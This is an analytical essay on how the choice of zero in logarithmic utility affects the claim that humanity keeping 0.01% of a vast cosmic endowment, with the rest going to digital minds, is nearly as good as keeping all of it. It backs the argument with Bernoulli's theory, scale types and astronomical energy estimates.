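# Where to set zero in logarithmic welfare, and what a tiny share of a vast endowment is worth

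## The claim that a tiny share is almost as good as everything

Economists and philosophers commonly assume that extra resources matter less to people the more they already have. The best-known exact version is logarithmic utility, on which doubling someone's resources adds the same amount to their welfare whether they start out poor or rich. Some writers on the long-term future similarly suggest that humanity could give away nearly all of the enormous wealth that advanced technology might bring and still be almost as well off as if it had kept everything. Whether logarithmic utility supports this claim depends on the level of resources at which welfare counts as zero, which few people choose explicitly.

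Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave the claim its sharpest form. Their subject was a future in which people share the world with conscious software. Some of these digital minds might be what Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call super-beneficiaries: beings far better than humans at turning resources into welfare. Software is quick to copy and may be cheap to run, and a fast enough computer could pack thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy which keeps one human alive for a month might keep ten digital minds going for a year. They then set out three ways of dividing everything there is:

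- (A) humans get 100% of resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get 100%;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Shulman and Bostrom reckon that (C) is about 99.99% as good as (B) to a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. They add that (C) may also be "90+% as desirable" as (A) from an ordinary human point of view. If both figures hold, each side gives up very little by compromising, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it looks attractive to make (C) more likely and (A) and (B) less likely. Their reasons range from hedging against moral error to realpolitik.

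The 99.99% presumably comes from simple proportion. Super-beneficiaries can multiply, so 99.99% of the resources supports about 99.99% as many of them at the same standard of living. Simple proportion would give humans only 0.01% of the welfare, though, and reaching 90% requires an assumption about how human welfare depends on resources. Shulman and Bostrom don't state that assumption, and they give no utility function or zero. Their reason is the "astronomical wealth" that digital minds would make possible, many orders of magnitude more than exists today. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) repeats the three policies and the figure and gives the same reason, again without a formula.

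Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, pointed out that a vast output per human does not by itself imply that a sliver of that output is nearly as good for humans as all of it. Mathers guesses that the missing step is diminishing marginal utility, with further resources helping people little once everyone has a very high standard of living. Shulman's remarks in a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, fit this guess. He said that it takes very little to give all existing humans a very high standard of living, and that people have less selfish use for a billion or a trillion times as much matter. For example, a galaxy from which no one could ever return to Earth would add little to anyone's private comfort.

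Bostrom had earlier been less sure. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) says it is "not obvious" how good astronomical resources would be for people now living. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of far more modest means, which suggests that the value of extra wealth drops off fast. But future technology might offer new things to buy, such as a greatly extended life or much greater mental powers, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why their value must fall sharply above some level. The 90% figure therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly returns diminish.

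### How logarithmic utility works

The logarithmic answer comes from the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who published it in Latin in 1738. The paper appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Bernoulli imagines a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, but Bernoulli thinks the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be ill-advised to refuse to buy it at that price. The ticket and the odds are the same for both men, so the difference must lie in how much each of them benefits from a ducat.

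He then proposes a rule. Any small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already has, so someone with twice the fortune gets half the benefit from one more ducat. Write x for the fortune, dx for a small gain and dy for the utility it adds. The rule is

dy = b · dx / x,

where b is a constant that fixes the size of the unit. Adding up these small gains, from a person's present fortune a to some other fortune x, gives

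y = b · log(x / a).

The result depends only on the ratio x/a, so going from 1,000 ducats to 10,000 adds exactly as much welfare as going from 10,000 to 100,000, although the second step takes ten times the money.

Bernoulli applied his curve to a person's whole fortune, including the power to earn. Later writers often apply it to a year's income or consumption. A convenient measure is the log unit, the welfare that a tenfold increase in resources adds. A doubling adds about 0.3 log units. Economists mostly use natural logarithms, in which a tenfold increase is 2.303 units. The table sets zero welfare at an income of $1,000 a year, so each entry in the last column is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of that row's income to $1,000.

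| Yearly income | Dollars added since the row above | Log units, counting from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | | −1 |
| $1,000 | $900 | 0 |
| $10,000 | $9,000 | 1 |
| $100,000 | $90,000 | 2 |
| $1,000,000 | $900,000 | 3 |

An extra $1,000 a year is worth 0.301 log units to someone who lives on $1,000 and 0.0043 to someone who lives on $100,000, about seventy times less. But however rich a person is, another tenfold increase adds another unit, so log utility differs from the looser idea that people eventually have enough.

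Bernoulli allowed exceptions to the rule. He mentions a rich prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats but needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, and who may well value that sum more than a poorer man would. He thought such cases "exceedingly rare". Bostrom's worry about extended life and greater mental powers is roughly that the future may contain many such cases, in which people of ordinary wealth can't afford a good that is worth a great deal to anyone who can.

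The logarithm was one of several candidates. Bernoulli was working on a puzzle about a coin-tossing game whose prize doubles with every toss before the first heads. The average prize is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay even twenty ducats to play. Under the logarithmic rule, the game is worth about three ducats to a player who owns ten and about six to one who owns a thousand. Another Swiss mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, had discussed the same game in a 1728 letter, which Bernoulli quotes. Cramer tried two other curves. On one, welfare stops rising at about 17 million ducats. On the other, it grows with the square root of wealth, so four times the money brings twice the welfare.

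Policy (C) has very different values under Cramer's two curves. With a ceiling, the 0.01% is as good for humans as the whole, if it is enough to bring each of them up to the ceiling. With the square root, it is 1% as good, because the square root of one ten-thousandth is one hundredth. These percentages are meaningful because both curves have a natural zero point, where having no resources gives no welfare.

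The logarithmic curve has no lowest point. Continued downwards, the table would put $10 a year at −2, $1 at −3 and one cent at −5, and each further division by ten would subtract another unit. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so policy (B), which leaves humans with nothing, has no place on the curve. Bernoulli, who drew the curve this way, replied that everyone alive possesses something. That was enough for his purposes, but it does not provide a lowest point from which to count.

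### Zero points and reference levels

The logarithmic curve doesn't determine the zero point, which is the level of resources at which welfare counts as zero, so someone has to choose it. The table sets it at $1,000 a year only to give round numbers. Setting it at $1 instead would add 3 to every entry in the last column. An income of $10,000 would then score 4 instead of 1, and $1,000,000 would score 6 instead of 3. The two incomes are 2 log units apart either way, but the lower one would go from being a third as good as the higher one to two-thirds as good.

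Shulman and Bostrom themselves mention, in a passage about comparing the strength of different minds' preferences, that in the standard theory of choice under risk, adding a constant to a person's utility function doesn't change any of that person's choices. Where zero is set therefore doesn't affect predictions of what people choose. But "90% as desirable" is a ratio of two utilities, and adding a constant to both changes the ratio.

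A reference level, unlike the zero point of a scale, is the situation from which someone measures a gain or a loss. Suppose a climber sets out from a base camp at 5,000 metres for a summit at 8,000, and turns back at 7,700. The climber has reached 96% of the summit's altitude and has done 90% of the climb. Both figures are correct, because the first is measured from sea level, the zero point of the scale, and the second from the camp, the reference level for this trip.

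For human welfare, present affluence is an obvious reference level, since people considering policy (C) will want to know whether it would leave them better off than they are now, and by how much. But present affluence would be a strange zero point, because life as people now live it would then be worth nothing to them. A more meaningful zero might be the level of consumption at which being alive is neither better nor worse for a person than being dead. Bernoulli's formula puts both the zero point and the reference level at the present fortune a, where x/a is 1 and the logarithm is 0. This caused no problem for Bernoulli, who only weighed gains against losses and never expressed the welfare from one fortune as a percentage of the welfare from another.

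### What giving up 99.99% costs

Two assumptions make the sum easy. The first is that the number of humans stays fixed. If humans used their resources to raise ever larger populations, total human welfare could grow in step with resources, much as it does for the super-beneficiaries, and the 0.01% might then be worth only about 0.01% of the whole. The second is that people divide what they have in the same proportions under (A) and (C). It is simplest to think of equal shares. Let E be the endowment, meaning all the resources there are to divide, per living person. Under (A) each person has E. Under (C) each person has the small share, E/10,000. The loss in log units is

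log(E) − log(E / 10,000) = log(10,000) = 4.

The loss in log utility does not depend on E. If the endowment is $10 million a year for each person, policy (C) leaves them with $1,000 a year, a loss of 4 log units. If it is $10 trillion a year, (C) leaves them with $1 billion, which is also a loss of 4 log units. Yet most people would call the first loss a catastrophe and might barely notice the second.

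The same calculation applies to other shares, and none of the losses depends on how much the universe holds. Bostrom and Shulman list several minimum portions that humanity might reasonably claim. One is 10% of all accessible resources, and accepting that instead of everything would lower each person's welfare by 1 log unit. Another is one quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each individual. If eight billion people divided everything equally, each would get 125,000 times as much, so accepting the quadrillionth would lower each person's welfare by 5.1 log units.

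Astronomical wealth, the stated reason for the 90% figure, therefore does not support it on its own. It guarantees that the small share is large in absolute terms, but the loss stays at 4 log units however big the endowment grows. Whether log utility supports "90+%" depends on the total against which those 4 units are measured. Losing 4 units out of 5 would be losing most of what humans could have had, while losing 4 out of 100 would be minor. The total depends on where zero is set, which Shulman and Bostrom do not specify.

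## Sorting the statements that need a zero from those that do not

Some statements about welfare are meaningless unless a zero has been set, while others need no zero. Temperature works the same way. Degrees Celsius are converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so a morning at 10°C and an afternoon at 20°C become 50°F and 68°F. The afternoon is warmer on both scales. If the next afternoon reaches 25°C, or 77°F, the further rise of 5°C, or 9°F, is half the rise between the morning and the first afternoon on either scale. But the first afternoon is "twice as warm" as the morning only in Celsius, because the ratio in Fahrenheit is 1.36.

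Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, on which both the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. Length and mass have ratio scales, on which only the unit is a convention. Zero length is zero in both metres and feet, so a plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. Temperature also has a ratio scale, the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. On that scale, the afternoon is only 3.5% hotter than the morning. Calculating that percentage from Celsius readings requires knowing where absolute zero lies.

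Utility functions normally give an interval scale because of how economists construct them. Some economists, the ordinalists, wanted to stop treating utility as a numerical quantity and keep only the order in which people rank outcomes. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than an order. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

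*Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* (Wakker, 2008) describes one way of doing this, the standard gamble of health economics. Researchers pick a good outcome, such as living out one's full life expectancy in perfect health, and a bad one, often immediate death. They then offer a choice between something in between, such as ten years in perfect health, and a gamble that gives the good outcome with probability p and the bad one otherwise. They look for the p at which the person is indifferent between the two. If the good outcome has utility 1 and the bad one 0, the ten years have utility p.

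The researchers chose the 1 and the 0. If they had chosen 212 and 32 instead, the ten years would get 32 + 180p, and the function would predict the same choices. Wakker explains that only the curvature of such a function has empirical meaning, not its level or unit. Units of utility are often called "utils", which makes them sound like quantities that one can add up or double. A forum post, *Terminology suggestion*, recommends "degrees utility" instead, as a reminder that the zero is as arbitrary as the unit.

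### Four kinds of statement

An outer constant is a number added to the logarithm, such as the 3 that moves the zero from $1,000 a year to $1. The table shows how adding such a constant affects four kinds of statement about yearly incomes, with welfare measured in log units.

| Kind of statement | Zero at $1,000 | Zero at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome is better: $100,000 or $10,000? | $100,000 (2 against 1) | $100,000 (5 against 4) |
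| How does the step from $10,000 to $1,000,000 compare with the step from $10,000 to $100,000? | Twice as large (2 against 1) | Twice as large (2 against 1) |
| How many times as good as $10,000 is $100,000? | 2 times | 1.25 times |
| Which total is larger: a million people on $100,000 or two million on $10,000? | Equal (2 million each) | Two million people (8 million against 5 million) |

Adding a constant to every welfare level preserves rankings because it raises all levels equally. It also preserves comparisons between differences, because the constant cancels in each subtraction. The constant doesn't cancel in a ratio of two levels, and a large enough constant can bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1.

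Moving the zero can change how two outcomes rank by total welfare only if their populations differ in size. It adds a constant c to each person's welfare, so the total for n people changes by n times c. If both outcomes have the same n, both totals change by the same amount and their order stays the same. If one has a million people and the other two million, the larger population's total changes by twice as much. A low zero therefore favours large populations of poorer people over small populations of richer people, and a high zero does the reverse. With the zero at $10,000, the two million people in the table would have a total welfare of zero, and the million people on $100,000 would have a much higher total.

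Shulman and Bostrom's 99.99% compares total welfare for different numbers of equally well-off digital minds, so it holds for any zero below those minds' standard of living. Their 90% for humans is a ratio of two welfare levels, so it depends on where the zero is set.

An outer constant also differs from an amount added to income before taking the logarithm. With log(x), going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds 0.301 log units, whatever the outer constant. With log(x + $1,000), the same step adds only 0.176. Adding to income in this way changes the curve and can change people's choices, so Wakker advises researchers to decide deliberately which situation counts as x = 0.

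### The zero hidden in a currency

A logarithm takes a plain number, but an income is a number of dollars. Someone who enters 50,000 for an income of $50,000 a year has divided by one dollar, perhaps unknowingly, which sets zero welfare at $1 a year. Entering the same income in cents sets the zero at one cent a year, and entering monthly pay in dollars sets it at $12 a year. As Wakker notes, multiplying all the inputs by some factor adds the logarithm of that factor to every utility, which changes nobody's choices. However, adding this constant does change the ratios between utility levels.

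A discussion in the comments under Salamon's *Checklist of rationality habits* (2012), on the forum LessWrong, shows how easily this sorting goes wrong. It concerned a man who had asked himself whether he would take a $70,000 pay cut to live near his college friends. To show the limits of arguing from logarithmic utility, one commenter gave natural logarithms of 10.8 for $50,000, 11.69 for $120,000 and 20.7 for a billion dollars. The commenter then asked whether a person with a billion dollars would really be only twice as happy as with $50,000.

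Another commenter replied that comparing these numbers "tells you pretty much nothing". Dividing every sum by a different amount before taking logarithms would fit log utility just as well, and would add the same constant to all three figures. So log utility does not imply that a billion dollars is twice as good. The next table repeats the comparison in log units with four different zeros, and treats both sums as yearly incomes.

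| Zero at | $50,000 | $1 billion | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 6.699 | 11.000 | 1.6 | 4.301 |
| $1 | 4.699 | 9.000 | 1.9 | 4.301 |
| $120 | 2.620 | 6.921 | 2.6 | 4.301 |
| $40,000 | 0.097 | 4.398 | 45 | 4.301 |

The "twice as happy" result came from setting zero welfare at one dollar. Someone who found that ratio absurdly low could have raised it to 45 by setting zero at a modest salary, without changing how welfare responds to money.

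The first commenter eventually accepted the correction, but still thought that log utility was more extreme than most people would expect. That complaint doesn't depend on where zero is set. For someone on $50,000, log utility makes a rise to $120,000 worth 0.38 log units and a rise to a billion worth 4.30. The smaller rise is thus worth 8.8% of the larger one, whichever currency the incomes are in. A person may well find that implausible, which would be a real objection to the curve.

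If the future holds quadrillions of very poor minds, each with slightly more than one unit of currency, the logarithm gives every one of them positive welfare, and with enough of them, their total welfare exceeds that of any smaller, happier population. One participant in the thread jokingly proposed a campaign for very large currency units, which would put all those minds below zero.

### The kept fraction

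The 8.8% is a ratio of differences, and policy (C) can have a number of the same kind. It requires a reference level, such as some present standard of living. Let D be the log units from the reference level up to the whole endowment, and d the log units that humans give up when they accept the small share. The small share then lies D − d above the reference level. The kept fraction is the part of the possible gain that humans still receive:

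kept fraction = (D − d) / D = 1 − d/D.

For a share of 0.01%, d is always 4. Suppose the reference level is $10,000 a year and the endowment is $10 trillion a year for each person. The endowment is a billion times the reference level, so D is 9 and the kept fraction is 1 − 4/9, or 56%. An outer constant cancels in both differences. The unit cancels in the division, so natural logarithms would change the 4 and the 9 to 9.2 and 20.7 but still give 56%.

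If the endowment were only $10 million a year, D would be 3 and the kept fraction would be −33%. The small share would then be $1,000 a year, which is below the reference level, and people would lose a third as much welfare as the whole endowment would have given them. For the kept fraction to reach 90%, D would have to be 40, meaning that each person's part of the endowment would be 10⁴⁰ times the reference level.

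The kept fraction does not depend on where zero is set, even though setting the zero at $10,000 and dividing one welfare level by the other gives the same 56%. "(C) gives people 56% of what they would gain by going from $10,000 a year to (A)" is true wherever the zero is, as long as welfare is logarithmic. "(C) is 56% as good as (A)" is true only if the zero is at $10,000. The kept fraction does depend on the reference level, and using $100,000 instead of $10,000 would lower it to 50%. But the reference level is part of the question, so anyone who thinks it is the wrong comparison can say so.

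We can say that (C) is some percentage as good as (A), without mentioning a reference level, only if welfare has a non-arbitrary zero, like absolute zero for temperature. A life no better or worse than being dead is still the obvious candidate, although philosophers disagree about how to define one.

### Whether the curve measures welfare

All these calculations treat the logarithm as a measure of welfare. But economists often infer utility functions from choices between risky options, and those choices may depend on how people feel about risk as well as on how much they benefit from money.

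Suppose a person is indifferent between $10,000 a year for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $100,000. Log utility fits this preference, because $10,000 lies halfway between the other two incomes in log units. Each tenfold increase in income may add the same welfare, but the person would make the same choices if every dollar added the same welfare and they disliked risk so much that a gamble that pays $50,500 on average was no better to them than a sure $10,000. In that case, going from $10,000 to $100,000 would add ten times as much welfare as going from $1,000 to $10,000.

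Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, a paper that the journal *Economic Theory* published in revised form in 2026, gives four such explanations of a single von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, one that flattens as wealth rises:

- An extra dollar always adds the same welfare, and the person is averse to risk in welfare.
- An extra dollar adds less welfare to a richer person, and the person is neutral about risk in welfare.
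- An extra dollar adds slightly less welfare to a richer person, who is also slightly averse to risk in welfare.
- An extra dollar adds more welfare to a richer person, and the person is strongly averse to risk in welfare.

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern function measures welfare. *Expected utility* (2002) quotes Leonard Savage, who in 1954 warned readers not to confuse the function with an "almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". Kenneth Arrow had gone further in 1951 and called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". John Harsanyi took the opposite view, that the function, suitably scaled, is welfare and that risk aversion is a by-product of diminishing returns.

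The disagreement matters a great deal for policy (C). With the reference level at $10,000 and the endowment at $10 trillion, the kept fraction is 56% if welfare is logarithmic and about 0.01% if every dollar adds the same welfare. Evidence about choices alone can't settle which figure is right.

Dietrich argues that choices can still reveal welfare if we also assume that a person's attitude to risk in welfare is the same at every level of welfare. If an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as a sure 1.4, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as a sure 2.4. The person for whom every dollar adds the same welfare breaks this rule. Adding $100,000 to both outcomes of the gamble above gives an even chance of $101,000 or $200,000. Under the assumption, that would be as good as a sure $110,000, but this person chooses by log utility and so would value it at about $142,000.

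Under the assumption, welfare W and utility U must satisfy

W = log(ρU + 1) / ρ,

where ρ (rho) is positive for people who like risk in welfare and negative for people who dislike it. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to W = U. The logarithm exists only if ρU + 1 is positive. Log utility runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so any ρ other than zero would make ρU + 1 negative somewhere. That leaves only W = U, and a person with logarithmic utility has logarithmic welfare.

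This result is neat, but it requires utility to be logarithmic even for incomes of a tiny fraction of a cent and incomes larger than the world economy, and nobody has observed choices at either extreme. If utility is logarithmic only over a middle range, other values of ρ are possible and the result no longer determines the shape of the welfare curve. People's attitude to risk in welfare also may not be constant.

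Anyone who rejects the assumption and accepts the objection in full can still use the arithmetic of log units to describe choices. The kept fraction becomes the lowest chance of getting everything that a person would accept in place of the sure small share. It no longer measures how much of the benefit people keep. Measuring that would take other evidence, such as people's own judgements of whether one improvement in their lives is bigger than another. Economists have studied welfare measures based on such comparisons, and according to Dietrich these typically leave the zero and the unit open as well.

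## Counting the factors of ten between subsistence and the whole endowment

The kept fraction depends on how many log units separate the reference level from the whole endowment. The examples so far used round dollar figures for the endowment, but estimates from physics and astronomy are better.

A galaxy has no dollar price, so the estimates need a physical measure. Power is convenient because a human body, a national economy and a star can all be measured in watts (joules per second). The table below takes the number of living people, 8.2 billion, from the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). The reachable universe in the last row is everything a signal leaving Earth today could ever get to.

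| Level | All living people together | Per person | Log units above previous row | Log units above affluence | Uncertainty in log units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human body | 8.2 × 10¹¹ W | 100 W | | −2.0 | 0.1 |
| World average energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ W | 2,300 W | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Affluent country | 8.2 × 10¹³ W | 10,000 W | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ W | 2.4 × 10⁷ W | 3.4 | 3.4 | under 0.1 |
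| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 5 × 10¹⁶ W | 9.3 | 12.7 | under 0.1 |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ W | 5 × 10²⁷ W | 11.0 | 23.7 | 0.3 |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ W | 5 × 10³⁶ W | 9.0 | 32.7 | 0.3 for its light, more for access |

Affluence is 2 log units above bare subsistence, and the whole endowment is about 33 log units above affluence. The rise from having just enough food to living like a present-day American is thus about 6% of the full distance.

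### The human rows

The 100 W figure for a human body comes from Shulman's 80,000 Hours conversation with Wiblin. It matches a diet of about 2,000 kilocalories a day. People need fuel and shelter as well as food, so subsistence in the everyday sense takes somewhat more power. The American Geosciences Institute's *How much energy does a person use in a year?* lists Sudan at 7.7 million British thermal units (Btu) per person in 2015, or about 260 W. Adding that to the body's 100 W would raise the first row by 0.6 log units.

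World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year and by 8.2 billion people gives 2,300 W each. The same review notes that two-thirds of this energy is wasted as heat, so counting only useful energy would lower the row's value by about 0.5.

For affluence, the US Energy Information Administration's *How much energy does a person use in a year?* gives 279 million Btu per American in 2023, or 9,300 W. Use has barely changed since. The law firm Mitchell Williams reports from a later EIA paper that the country used 96 quadrillion Btu in 2025, which is about 9,400 W for each of its 342.6 million people. Other rich countries differ more. The American Geosciences Institute gives 124 million Btu per person for Britain and 401 million for Canada,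 or roughly 4,100 W and 13,400 W. Both are within 0.4 log units of the 10,000 W in the table.

### The astronomical rows

The four larger totals come from Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a study of how much of the cosmos a civilisation could ever observe or affect. The Sun's output is known very precisely. Ord rounds it to 4 × 10²⁶ W, while Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) uses 3.8 × 10²⁶ W. The number of stars in the Milky Way is less certain. *An advanced approach for definition of the "Milky Way galaxies-analogues"* (Vavilova et al., 2024) gives a range of 100 to 400 billion, which is a factor of two, or 0.3 log units, either side of 200 billion.

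The last row needs more explanation, because the universe has no obvious edge. Space is expanding, and in the standard cosmological model the expansion keeps accelerating, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those that astronomers can currently observe.

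Galaxy surveys provide a check on Ord's figure for total power. *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2015) reports that the universe now generates 1.5 × 10³⁵ W per cubic megaparsec (a cube 3.26 million light years on each side). Ord's sphere contains about 5.4 × 10¹¹ such cubes, so its output would be 8 × 10⁴⁶ W, twice Ord's figure. An earlier analysis of a smaller sample, *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2014), found 1.12 × 10³⁵ W per cubic megaparsec, or 0.85 × 10³⁵ W without a correction for the starlight that dust absorbs. These values imply totals of 6 × 10⁴⁶ W and 4.6 × 10⁴⁶ W. All three results are within about 0.3 log units of Ord's. Cosmic output is declining, but the 40% drop over the past 2.3 billion years is only 0.2 log units.

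Star counts vary more. Ord gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³ stars for the affectable universe, while *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Most stars are far dimmer than the Sun, so multiplying the latter count by the Sun's output gives too high a total, 8 × 10⁴⁷ W, which is twenty times Ord's.

### How much of it people could reach

Ord's boundary applies to light, and spacecraft are slower. At a steady 10% of light speed, a civilisation could reach a tenth as far in every direction, and so a thousandth of the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg consider self-replicating probes that coast between galaxies and lose speed as space expands. They calculate that these probes could reach 4.13 billion galaxies if launched at 99% of light speed, 762 million at 80%, and 116 million at 50%.

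A civilisation might also want its resources close together. Gravity binds the Milky Way to a few dozen neighbouring galaxies, the Local Group, and the expansion of the universe will eventually carry everything else out of reach. In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Hooper (2018) imagines a civilisation that surrounds stars with energy collectors and uses the stars' own energy to move them closer. It could gather stars from several tens of megaparsecs away and increase its available energy several thousandfold.

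The next table puts these estimates on one scale. For the probes, it multiplies Ord's power by the number of galaxies reached divided by his 20 billion. This slightly understates Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate, because they count only bright galaxies. For Hooper's scheme, it treats the Local Group as two Milky Ways.

| Estimate of the endowment | Log units above affluence |
|---|---|
| *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* output throughout Ord's sphere | 33.0 |
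| Ord, everything that light can reach | 32.7 |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, launch at 99% of light speed | 32.0 |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, launch at 80% | 31.3 |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, launch at 50% | 30.5 |
| Ord, steady travel at 10% | 29.7 |
| Hooper, stars brought home | about 27.5 |

The largest and smallest estimates differ by a factor of about 300,000, but this is only 5.5 of about 30 log units. A delay would matter even less unless it were extremely long. Ord calculates that waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range. Waiting a billion years would put about 20% out of range, a loss of 0.1 log units.

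The cosmological model could be wrong. Ord assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Recent measurements by DESI, a survey that maps millions of galaxies, have cast doubt on this. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits a simple model in which dark energy weakens. Given the chosen data and starting assumptions, the probability in this model that the expansion eventually reverses and the universe collapses is 93.8%, which is not a general forecast because it is conditional on the model. If the acceleration ended, more galaxies would come within reach, but a collapse would set a deadline for using them. Ord notes that without acceleration there might be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies, although decaying matter and rival civilisations would probably still keep the usable amount finite.

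### Energy or money

Log utility usually applies to money, which does not necessarily grow at the same rate as energy. According to the Energy Institute, world energy demand grew 6-fold over the past 75 years and the world economy grew 14-fold. In factors of ten, that is 0.8 for energy and 1.1 for money.

Advanced technology could widen the gap. In Wiblin and Shulman's conversation, Shulman estimates that capturing 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth would provide a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 W, so if computers became as efficient as brains, each person's million watts could run 50,000 artificial workers. At $100 an hour, around the clock, each worker would earn $876,000 a year, and the 50,000 together would earn about $44 billion. (Shulman rounds up to more than $50 billion.)

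Going from 10,000 watts to a million watts is 2 log units, while going from $100,000 a year to $44 billion a year is 5.6. If the extra 3.6 units came from a single jump in efficiency that then applied to every larger endowment, the distance from affluence to the reachable universe would be 36.3 log units instead of 32.7.

Measuring the gain at today's wages surely exaggerates it, since nobody would pay $100 an hour for labour that plentiful. Measuring it in energy may understate it, because a watt that runs a brilliant doctor does more for people than a watt that heats a badly insulated house. Either measure works for a rough count, provided the reference level and the endowment are in the same unit, watts or dollars.

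### A year's flow or a lifetime's stock

Watts measure a flow, like income. Ord also gives a stock, the total energy of the affectable universe, about 10⁷⁰ joules. An equal share for each living person would be 1.2 × 10⁶⁰ joules. Someone who uses 10,000 W for 80 years consumes 2.5 × 10¹³ joules, so the distance from an affluent lifetime to one person's share of the stock is 46.7 log units, 14 more than in the table of flows.

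Much of this difference comes from energy that may be useless. Dark energy makes up 69% of the stock, and stars will radiate less than 0.001% of the mass of all matter as light. Counting only starlight leaves at most 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules and reduces the distance to 41.2 log units. The remaining 8.5 extra units come from the difference in duration. At the present rate, 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules would last about 25 billion years, roughly 300 million times as long as an 80-year life.

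Whether people benefit from those 8.5 units depends on how long they live, but taking the logarithm of a lifetime total is a poor way to value a longer life. Most people would rather spend $50,000 a year for fifty years than $2.5 million in one year and then die, although the totals are equal. It makes more sense to take the logarithm of each year's consumption and add up the results. If consumption is steady and the lives are equally long, comparing yearly consumption then gives the same kept fraction as comparing lifetimes.

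The economist Steven Landsburg once ran into trouble by putting too small a stock into such a calculation. Landsburg imagined a trapeze artist who works without a net and has a small probability p of a fatal fall. Let W be the artist's wealth and E the sum on which living would be exactly as attractive as being dead. With natural logarithms, the artist's welfare is ln(W/E), counting death as zero. A net removes a risk of losing all of it, so the net is worth p · ln(W/E). By Bernoulli's rule, paying a small price C for the net costs C/W. Setting the two equal gives

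C = p · W · ln(W/E).

The price is p times W · ln(W/E), and economists would call W · ln(W/E) the value of the artist's life. Empirical estimates of that value are usually around $10 million. Landsburg set W at $50,000, the modest savings of a young performer. A value of $10 million then requires ln(W/E) to be 200, which makes E about 7 × 10⁻⁸³ dollars. For a value of $100 million, E would have more than 860 zeros after the decimal point. Landsburg wondered whether this discredited the whole method of valuing lives.

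Readers found the error, and Landsburg agreed with them. W has to cover everything the artist will consume over the rest of a lifetime, and $50,000 is closer to one year's consumption. If W is $5 million instead, a life worth $10 million requires ln(W/E) to be only 2, which makes E $677,000 for the whole lifetime. Understating W by a factor of 100 had raised the gap between W and E from 0.87 factors of ten to 87.

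Yearly figures would also have worked if Landsburg had used them throughout. Suppose, for illustration, that the artist consumes $50,000 a year and that E is $1,000 a year. Each year of life is then worth $50,000 × ln(50), or $196,000, and thirty years are worth $5.9 million.

### One person or everyone

The distances between rows in the first table are the same for all living people together as for each person. Comparing one person's 10,000 W with the whole universe's 4 × 10⁴⁶ W gives a distance of 42.6 log units instead of 32.7, which would be right only if a single person were going to own everything.

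Population growth has little effect on each person's share of the endowment unless it is enormous. The Census Bureau projects a peak of 10.6 billion people in 2092, which would lower each share by 0.1 log units. If humans spread through the galaxy and multiplied to 10²⁰, each share would be about 10 log units smaller.

### What is there and what people could use

Much of the matter within reach may never be worth collecting. Ord points out that dark matter and the thin plasma between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and that people may find no use for either. Most of the mass could also be lost in moving it. In a calculation in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a civilisation that gathers distant matter before cosmic expansion separates it ends up with only 7.7% of the total reachable mass. If it could not use gas and dark matter to power the move, the yield would fall by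 another two orders of magnitude. Together these losses come to about 3 log units.

Time is a greater obstacle for people who are alive now. Ord calculates that getting to half of the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years, even at light speed. Anyone who wanted to return could go only half as far as the edge, which would put about 2 billion galaxies within range. The Sun's energy, by contrast, reaches anywhere among the planets within minutes or hours. Shulman expects people there to keep building solar panels and computers until the next ones cost more than they are worth, which might happen well before they had captured all the sunlight.

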